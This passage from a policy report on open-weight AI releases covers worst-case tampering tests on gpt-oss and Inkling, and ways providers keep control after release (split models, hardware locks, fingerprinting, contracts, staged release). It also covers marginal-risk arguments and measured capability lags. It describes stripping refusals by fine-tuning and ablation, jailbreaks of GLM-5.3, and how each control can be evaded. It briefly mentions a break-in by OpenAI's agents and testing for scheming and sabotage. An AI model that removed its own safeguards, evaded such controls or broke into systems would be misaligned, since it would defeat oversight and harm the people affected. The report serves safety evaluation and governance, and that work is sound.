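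The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on OpenAI's test of practical biology know-how that is hard to find in print, and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It could not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

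The comparison also helps explain why data filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. Besides removing harmful material, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data. It had not done this for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Once both models had been trained to comply, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all text on a subject, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

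Training on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with a terminal and a browser, made little difference to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser contributed useful information only 4% of the time.

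Most of the failures came from weak general skills. The model wasted time on slow commands, handled tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches. Repeated attempts would improve an attacker's chances only slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

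The researchers who tested gpt-oss acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They had fairly little training data, used simple software around the model and did not train it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They found that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but they did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison may understate what those models could do.

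The cyber result applies only to gpt-oss with the tools of 2025, not to later models. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Better software around gpt-oss might also fix some of the failures that held it back, without changing its weights.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

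The AI company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of the company's own tests. The first covered dangerous science and cyberattacks, and the second covered a broad range of other misuse, including by agents. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, using text, images and audio in 17 languages.

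Four outside organisations received early access, each with a different subject:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the models break the company's rules.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit, tested help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
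- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

None of them found that the models would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, or that the models' safeguards were meaningfully weaker.

The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, because it does not consider refusals a lasting safeguard once weights are public. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

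The outside testing covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and Apollo's part covers a model that misbehaves on its own, which OpenAI's study did not. But the simulated attacker was weaker. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be good at the dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines reports conclusions without scores and does not say whether the outside testers could alter the weights, so readers cannot tell how close either model came to a dangerous level.

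Even so, few developers do this much. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for testing, and most met none.

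### A procedure for testing an open release

Nobody has yet established a standard way to test for the worst case, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists how to do it rigorously as an open problem. The published tests nevertheless suggest a workable procedure:

1. Fix the weights. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss that it judged similar to the final one. A short set of tests on the exact file to be released would confirm this.
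2. Describe the attacker, and decide which results would stop the release. Do both before testing, so that nobody can weaken the attacker or move the threshold after seeing a bad result.
3. Remove the refusals in at least two ways, such as fine-tuning and refusal ablation, and try many settings. Measure the model throughout, as Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, recommend. A comparison of only the start and the end can miss a version in between that is both compliant and capable.
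4. Train the model for each dangerous subject, with the tools an attacker would have. Keep some tasks out of the training, and block websites that contain the answers, as OpenAI did for its hacking puzzles.
5. Try other changes, such as merging, pruning and quantisation. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely skip.
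6. Compare the result with the released model and with human experts.
7. Give outside testers full access, and let them choose their own attacks.
8. Publish the attacker's assumed resources, the methods that failed as well as those that worked, and the changes that would call for new tests.

The assumed attacker matters most, because almost any model can look safe against a weak one. The table lists the main choices, using OpenAI's study as a starting point.

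| Choice | What OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss | When to assume more |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Over $1 million in computing | A government or a large criminal group might want the model |
| Data | Public, in-house and artificial exercises | The attacker could obtain the documents that a filter removed |
| Tools | A browser, a terminal and simple supporting software | Specialised hacking software or teams of agents are available |
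| Time horizon | The methods of 2025 | The model will probably stay in use for years |

A provider should usually plan for the most capable attacker who might publish a modified model, because everyone else can then download it. The budget assumed for the attacker should also fit the harm being tested. A million dollars is reasonable for someone planning a biological attack, but unnecessary for testing whether a model will help a teenager write malware.

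The time horizon is the easiest choice to overlook. Tampering gets cheaper after release, and a provider can leave a margin for this when it sets its threshold. It can also repeat the tests each year on the published weights. If the results got worse, it couldn't recall the model, but it could warn hospitals, software firms and others who might be harmed.

Small developers cannot spend a million dollars on every release. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler evaluation for models well below the frontier. Developers who run worst-case tests have to guard the results, since a successful test produces a model they hope nobody else will make. OpenAI kept its modified versions of gpt-oss private and described its training methods only in general terms.

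Deciding when to stop a release may be harder than running the tests. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify wider access to a model, or which changes in the model's abilities should halt the expansion. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

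## Ways to keep partial control after the model leaves the provider

Tests before release can miss a danger, so a provider may want to give customers more access than a hosted service does while keeping some of its six powers. Most technical methods withhold something the model needs to run, such as part of its weights or a key. Contracts, staged releases and the rules of download sites can add some control where the technology does not.

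### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Many customers want a model's weights so that they can retrain it, and would be happy for somebody else to run it. With hosted fine-tuning, these customers send training data and instructions to the provider, which adjusts a copy of the model and keeps it on its own computers. Thinking Machines offers such a service, called Tinker, which lets customers choose their own data, loss functions and training procedure. The company says this captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, maintain its safeguards and revoke access.

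When customers fine-tune a model that the provider hosts, the provider keeps all six powers, but customers gain a new way to do harm. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies they cite used such services. Screening the training jobs catches only some attacks, and the auditing agent that examined fine-tuning jobs missed about 44% of them. The provider can still catch attacks later by running its usual filters on everything the retrained model writes.

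Hosted fine-tuning is already in commercial use and would suit a software firm that wants a specialised model, but it does not help a hospital that cannot send patient records to another company.

### Splitting a model between user and server

A provider can give the customer the first of a model's layers and keep the rest. The two sides then produce each token together:

1. The customer's machine runs the first layers and obtains the internal states.
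2. It sends those states to the provider.
3. The provider runs the remaining layers and returns the next token.
4. The customer's machine adds that token to the text and starts again.

The provider can stop answering, change its own layers, or run a probe on the states it receives. It also sees the whole answer, because it produces every token. Only the prompt stays on the customer's machine, but the provider could probably reconstruct much of it from the states.

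The main drawback is delay, because every new token needs its own round trip. At 50 milliseconds a trip, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer. Each trip carries little data, only 16 kilobytes if the states for one token consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers.

When a provider releases a model but keeps some of its layers, security depends on how hard those layers are to replace. If the provider keeps only the last layer, an attacker can collect many pairs of the states sent to it and the answers returned, then train a substitute. Keeping more layers makes this harder, but at some point the provider is running most of the model and might as well host all of it. Before relying on a split, a provider would have to attack it and measure how hard it is to train a good substitute.

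Splitting also works poorly with GRAM's deletable modules. GRAM puts part of each module in every layer, so if a provider published the reduced model and ran only the virology module on its own server, a model with 40 layers would need 40 round trips per token. It is simpler for the provider to host the full model separately.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

A hardware lock lets the whole model run at the customer's site, but only on chips that the provider has approved. A typical design would work like this:

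1. The provider encrypts the weights and delivers the file.
2. The customer's processor, which contains a secret key from its manufacturer, sends a signed report of which chip it is and what software it is running.
3. The provider checks the report and sends back a decryption key that only that chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the customer's other programs cannot read.
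5. The key expires after a set period, perhaps 30 days, and the chip has to ask for another.

A provider can withdraw the model, or retire a faulty version, by refusing to renew the key. If the approved software includes a filter, the customer can't leave it out. The provider still sees no requests unless the software also sends reports. Renewal is awkward on a network with no outside connection, because somebody has to carry new keys in. Longer-lasting keys would avoid that, but the provider could not withdraw the model until they expired.

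The lock would stop a thief who copies the encrypted file, and a customer who keeps using the model after the contract ends. It would not stop someone who extracts the decrypted weights from a chip, and one extraction is enough, because that person can publish an unencrypted copy that runs anywhere. Tse and colleagues describe encrypted weights with keys managed on the processor as promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier-size model.

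*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues for moving control of open-weight models to the hardware, because published weights spread like encryption software, whereas chips are physical objects that somebody can inspect. It warns that closing access to the weights would push their use into places that are harder to see. However, an attacker with a published model needs only one set of chips without the control, and many such chips are already in use.

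Controls in chips could also enable censorship or political repression. The paper therefore recommends requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a constraint, along with public logs, independent audits and powers that expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards would slow any emergency response, but the delay is reasonable for controls that could affect so many users.

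### Running a model on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with numbers it cannot read. If Enc encrypts a number and Dec decrypts it, the scheme provides two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, such that

Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b

Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so a provider could run one on an encrypted request and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. The other steps must be approximated using the same two operations. Each multiplication adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and removing it takes a lot of computation.

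This arrangement protects the customer's privacy and keeps the weights with the provider, which can still change or withdraw the model. The provider cannot see requests, but it could in principle still block harmful answers. Suppose an encrypted classifier computes f, which is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a safe one. The provider multiplies the encrypted answer by (1 − f), so a customer who decrypts a harmful answer gets only zeros. The provider never learns that it blocked an answer, so it cannot ban the customer or study the attempt.

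The provider can also instead give the customer encrypted weights to run, then decrypt the results itself. The provider can refuse to decrypt a result, and it sees any result it decrypts.

Either way, the method is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion, more than a thousand times as many, so a safety plan for a capable language model cannot rely on encrypted computation yet.

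### Tracing a copy to its source

An investigator who finds a suspicious model may want to know which model it descends from or who leaked it. Descent is easier to establish, because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a modified model stays measurably close to its parent. Providers can also mark the weights themselves, as opposed to the text a model writes, or plant a fingerprint, such as a secret question they have trained the model to answer oddly. By asking that question, the investigator can test a service without seeing its weights.

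To find a leaker, the provider must give each recipient a differently marked copy. If each copy is marked by its answers to ten secret questions, with a hundred possible answers each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, enough for every customer. But two dishonest customers could average their copies and weaken both marks. With a public download, everyone gets the same file, so tracing can identify the model but not the person who misused it.

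Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat these methods with some effort, but say they make anonymous misuse harder and help establish responsibility afterwards. Tracing therefore restores only a limited ability to identify users, and only after something has gone wrong. It might deter an employee who could lose their career, but an attacker who runs a public model privately leaves nothing for an investigator to examine.

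### Contracts for models on closed networks

Many installed models have no technical lock, so the provider depends on its contract with the customer. Anthropic said it had no visibility and no "kill switch" at the Pentagon, which shows that a provider may have little else to rely on. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI reached an agreement with the US government in February 2026 that contained explicit red lines, or prohibited uses.

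A provider that sets a red line, meaning a use it forbids, still needs a way to find out whether customers cross it. Enforcement depends largely on where the model runs. If the contract requires the customer to use a cloud where the provider runs its own filters, the provider can block forbidden requests as they arrive. If the contract lets the customer install the model on a closed network, however, the provider will probably learn of a breach only from an audit, a whistleblower or the press.

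OpenAI's own open-weight models weaken its bargaining position. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that the government can run gpt-oss on isolated classified networks without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. A customer therefore has to accept the red lines on a hosted model only as long as that model is worth choosing over the free alternative.

A contract can still be quite effective with a customer such as a hospital, which risks its reputation and licence if it breaks the terms. The contract can require the hospital to run the supplied filter, keep logs for an agreed period, report incidents and install corrected weights within a few days. An auditor could check part of this by sending test requests through the installed system and reading a sample of the logs. A government agency is harder to hold to such terms because it can classify the evidence.

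### Staged release

A provider that plans to publish weights can first host the model and widen access in stages. According to Thinking Machines, early hosted access lets defenders find and patch weaknesses in their systems, and fine-tuning access lets vetted defenders build their own tools. Vetted researchers can study the model's internals. Monitored public access then shows how people misuse the model while the provider can still respond. The company does not assume that publication will follow.

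The public stage can reveal misuse too rare to appear in a small trial. If one user in 10,000 discovers a new kind of misuse, a trial with 50 partners will almost certainly miss it, whereas 100,000 subscribers would produce about ten cases. But if the provider has already announced a publication date, an absence of misuse in the logs is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can wait two weeks and use a copy that nobody monitors.

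### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026. It said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but was worse at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that Z.ai would give selected launch partners access first and release the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. Only verified users would have access to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

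SiliconANGLE's launch report already listed the model as available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service. The weights followed on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days ahead of schedule, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze.

Little is public about what Z.ai learned in those 11 days. The model card published with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed scores for coding and hacking but no findings from the safety evaluation. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, saying that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, Z.ai is a co-author of their framework, and the source they cite is the company's own statement of 14 August, which could only describe a plan.

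The evaluation probably could not have stopped the release. Z.ai had set a date before the results were in, and neither Reuters nor Axios mentions any result that would have led it to withhold the weights. The time was also short for an outside check. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, although some of that time may have passed before testing began. A narrower test can be faster. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. An 11-day window may therefore be enough for a preliminary look at one danger.

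The stronger safeguards were also of limited use after the weights were published. Z.ai told Reuters about systems that screen requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, and an attacker can remove it. Anyone able to run the model could bypass the "trusted access" programme by downloading it, which required no approval according to Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

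The delay could still have helped by giving defenders time to repair their software. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them decades old. The company's public register separates flaws already made public from those still under disclosure, which the software's maintainers usually know about but the public does not. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to make repairs, so some of the flaws may still have been unrepaired when the weights came out. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 on 25 August could use it to search the same programs for flaws.

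*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the main model were still pending. If Flash has much of the main model's hacking skill, delaying the main model's weights protected even less than it seemed to. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws.

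The release does set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the other organisation behind Tse and colleagues' framework, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. The next provider to delay a release could leave the date open, state in advance which results would keep the weights private, and publish its findings.

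### Download sites and hosting companies

Once a provider publishes a model, most people get it from a few large websites. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining point of control. A platform can ask people to identify themselves before they download a model, which would restore a little of the provider's knowledge of its users. It can also delete a model, though not the copies people already have. GLM-5.3's page showed over 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by others.

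Models without refusals are now common on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is the popular name for refusal ablation. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

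The two counts cover different labels, so they are a poor measure of growth between May and July, but the increase since 2024 is large. Both rely on uploaders' labels, so they miss any stripped model that its maker did not label. They may also include several compressed copies of the same model, and they do not measure how many people use these models or for what.

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but that many others remain. He questions how the site applies its content policy to uncensored models, and he considers the issue more pressing since Nvidia bought the company.

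Deleting every such model would hurt defenders, because some security firms use uncensored models to test defences. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after safeguards on leading American models had stopped those models from helping. GLM-5.2 still had its refusals, but the case shows that defenders sometimes need a model less restricted than the hosted ones. A platform with limited staff would do better to start by deleting the most capable stripped models, because a small one adds little danger even if it never refuses.

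A provider's licence can forbid certain uses and require anyone who modifies the model to pass the terms on. Tse and colleagues cite a May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, which found that modified models do not reliably keep such restrictions when people upload them again to model-sharing sites. The losses compound with each generation. If each new upload kept the terms 70% of the time, only about a third of models three steps from the original would still carry them.

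Platforms could fix much of this by tracing where uploaded models come from. If a site recognises that an upload descends from GLM-5.3, it can attach the original terms automatically, whatever the uploader wrote. That would inform honest users and give the platform grounds for removing a model, but it would not restrain a criminal. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, which proposes fuller documentation and licence terms, also acknowledges that these need to be backed by technical detection and robust enforcement.

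Companies that run open-weight models for customers may be a stronger point of control than download sites. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which at one byte each would need ten processors with 80 GB of memory each. Few people own that much hardware, so many will use a hosting company, which can read requests, block answers and close accounts much as the original provider could.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 makes some use of this. According to noze, it is close to the permissive MIT licence, except that a business offering the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. The clause covers the largest cloud companies, which probably have good controls already, but exempts the small hosts that may not have them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that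 sells access to models without safeguards and has not yet set up robust identity checks.

Law could close part of this gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate liability for foreseeable harm, which would give small hosts a reason to check their customers. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models puts more of the burden on developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release and encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to users. Under the same code, a company that significantly changes a model can become its provider, with a provider's duties.

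### Which methods extend the provider's sight

| Method | What the provider keeps | Who can get round it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | All six powers | Customers whose misuse escapes the checks | In commercial use |
| Split model | Sight of answers and internal states; can block, change and withdraw | Anyone who can rebuild the missing layers | Simple to build, but security needs testing |
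| Hardware lock | Can change and withdraw; can block if the approved software includes a filter | Anyone who extracts the weights from a chip | Not shown at frontier scale |
| Computing on encrypted requests | Can change and withdraw; can block without seeing | Users whose requests the encrypted filter misses | Tens of millions of weights |
| Tracing | Some knowledge of who leaked a copy | Anyone who removes the marks or stays out of sight | Usable but fragile |
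| Contract | Whatever the customer agrees to report | A customer who conceals a breach | In common use |
| Staged release | All six powers until publication | Anyone who waits for the weights | In use, with few stated stopping rules |
| Platform rules | Some knowledge of downloaders; can end downloads | Anyone with another source | In use, unevenly enforced |

Only hosted fine-tuning and split models let a provider monitor the model continuously without the customer's cooperation, because part of the work always stays on the provider's machines. A hardware lock preserves the provider's control over the model more than its ability to monitor it, and only until somebody extracts the weights. A staged release delays the loss of all the provider's powers over the model, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time or the provider is prepared to cancel publication.

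For a hospital that must keep its data on site, the most realistic choice today is a contract that gives the provider or an independent auditor regular access to logs. A provider that publishes its weights has no similar agreement with the people most likely to misuse them, so it must decide beforehand whether it can accept the harm those people might do.

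## Comparing a release with what is already available

A provider can defend publishing a model's weights without showing that the model is safe. It can argue that the release adds little risk because anyone who wants to do harm can already download something just as capable. The risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible is called its marginal risk. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines for Inkling.

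### What the marginal-risk argument assumes

As a formula,

marginal risk = H(with the release) − H(without it)

where H is the harm to expect over some period, from all sources. The provider estimates the difference once, before release, by testing its model against the alternatives. Nobody has to watch the model afterwards, which is why the argument suits open releases so well. Retraining doesn't undo it either, as long as the testers retrained the rival models as hard as their own.

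The reasoning is sound for a criminal who can choose between two equally good free models, since taking one away would not stop him. But the difference between the two values of H can be small even when both are large, so a release can pass the comparison when the world is already dangerous.

The result also depends on which alternatives the comparison includes. If it includes hosted models, nearly every open release will pass, because the best hosted models are usually more capable. But someone who misuses a hosted model has to get past its filters. When CAISI measured what American models could do, it used versions without their providers' filters. That is the right way to compare abilities, but a provider estimating marginal risk should compare its release with the filtered versions available to the public.

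Two models of equal ability can also differ greatly in price. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro did about equally well on its short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. Paying about 45 times less would matter a lot to somebody attacking thousands of targets, but a comparison of test scores would miss the difference.

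### How small steps add up

If providers released only models that were no more capable than the best one already available, the argument could never make things worse. In practice they allow themselves a margin, by concluding that a release adds no "material" or "meaningful" risk. If a is the ability of a model and ε the margin, release number n passes when

aₙ ≤ aₙ₋₁ + ε

Each release then becomes the baseline for the next, so after n releases the limit has risen to a₀ + nε, even though every provider has followed the rule and no single provider is responsible for the total increase.

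ExploitBench tests how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 real flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The best score among downloadable models therefore rose by 30 points in the ten weeks between 16 June and 25 August 2026. A rule that let each release raise the best score by up to eight points would have allowed Kimi K3 and blocked GLM-5.3. But Z.ai could have satisfied that rule by first publishing two intermediate versions that scored about 40% and 48%.

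A much stricter margin would be hard to enforce because the tests are not precise enough. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its report on that model, but at 24% in a later assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute.

A score may also not show whether a model can complete the most important step of an attack. In that joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An eight-point gain from finishing exploits helps an attacker more than the same gain from starting more of them.

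Fine-tuning can also improve a published model after the comparison. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could have started from the same public weights. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, discusses how states will train models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. A provider should therefore consider what others could turn its weights into, as well as what the model can do on the day of release.

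A provider could stop the drift by comparing each release with what people could download on a stated date and counting the total increase since then, or by setting a ceiling that no comparison can raise. But once a rival has published a model above the ceiling, a provider that holds back protects the world much less, so a ceiling works best when it applies to every developer.

Some people extend the marginal-risk argument to models not yet released. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. He may well be right in the long run, but if a rival is going to publish an equal model in four months, the marginal risk of publishing now is roughly the harm attackers could do in those four months.

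### How long a hosted model's safeguards protect the world

The same comparison applies to hosted models, because a provider's filters and bans keep a dangerous ability from the public only until someone publishes the weights of a model that is about as capable.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 makes it possible to estimate how long that takes. To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

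p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which for the overall comparison came from 35 models and 15 sets of tests. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance at some task would, with 400 more points, succeed about 91% of the time.

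GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026. If these lags are typical, a provider can rely on monitoring for about six months before a model with similar overall ability is available to run offline, and for about four months in the case of hacking.

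The overall figure is not reliable for every subject, because one number per model cannot distinguish a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in virology from one with the opposite profile. CAISI's science tests also cover ordinary science, not help with weapons. Public tests may make the lag look shorter than it is, because developers can train for them. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

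The lag for one release also does not predict the lag for the next. When GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview was already far ahead, scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Whether Mythos Preview's safeguards would matter for four months or two years depended on models that did not yet exist.

Watching a hosted model is still useful after an equally capable one can be downloaded. Many people lack the hardware or skill to run a very large model themselves, so they will keep using hosted services. Monitoring the hosted model for misbehavior that no user asked for is as valuable as before, because the downloadable model doesn't make the hosted one safer.

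Monitoring may lengthen the lag. A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which here means training its model on a rival's answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If distillation does help this much, a provider can delay open rivals by detecting and closing accounts that collect answers in bulk.

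### Conflicting measurements of the lag

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, with different results. AISI ran two kinds of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In the second, called "The Last Ones", models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only to around step 11, as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

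The institute therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a stall can mean either that the model lacked a hacking skill or that it lost track of a long plan. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

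Graphistry and Semgrep each found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks or finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios. This need not contradict CAISI's results, because CAISI's tests gave more weight to exploiting flaws than to finding them. In Z.ai's own results, the later GLM-5.3 also compared better with its rivals at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It beat every rival on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but trailed by almost 24 points on ExploitBench.

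The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's launch. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated company had no defenders, and a real one might notice the first failure. The assessment shows that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, but it does not give a reliable lag in months because the overall estimate rests on ExploitBench alone.

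The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ more sharply. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests, which put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits without human help. The hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* gives the counts as 50 exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the weights of a comparable model were public four to five months later. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 where closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

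| Measured by | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | One average for many subjects |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Relies on public tests |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Tests skills one at a time |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months | Few networks, no defenders |
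| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4–5 months | Mainly one skill, tested by a competitor |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months | A single index for several skills |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each organisation measured. Open models seem to catch up sooner on single skills, such as exploiting a given flaw, than on long attacks that need many skills. Consistent with this, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, although this was the firm's best result for any openly available model. A planner who needs a deadline should use the shorter lag for single skills, because a skilled attacker may only need help with one step.

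Models with similar abilities did not make those abilities equally easy to access. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a comparison, but the US and UK institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

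### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only a closed model has a dangerous ability, its provider can lend it to defenders. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. For any one flaw, the head start helps only if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < lag

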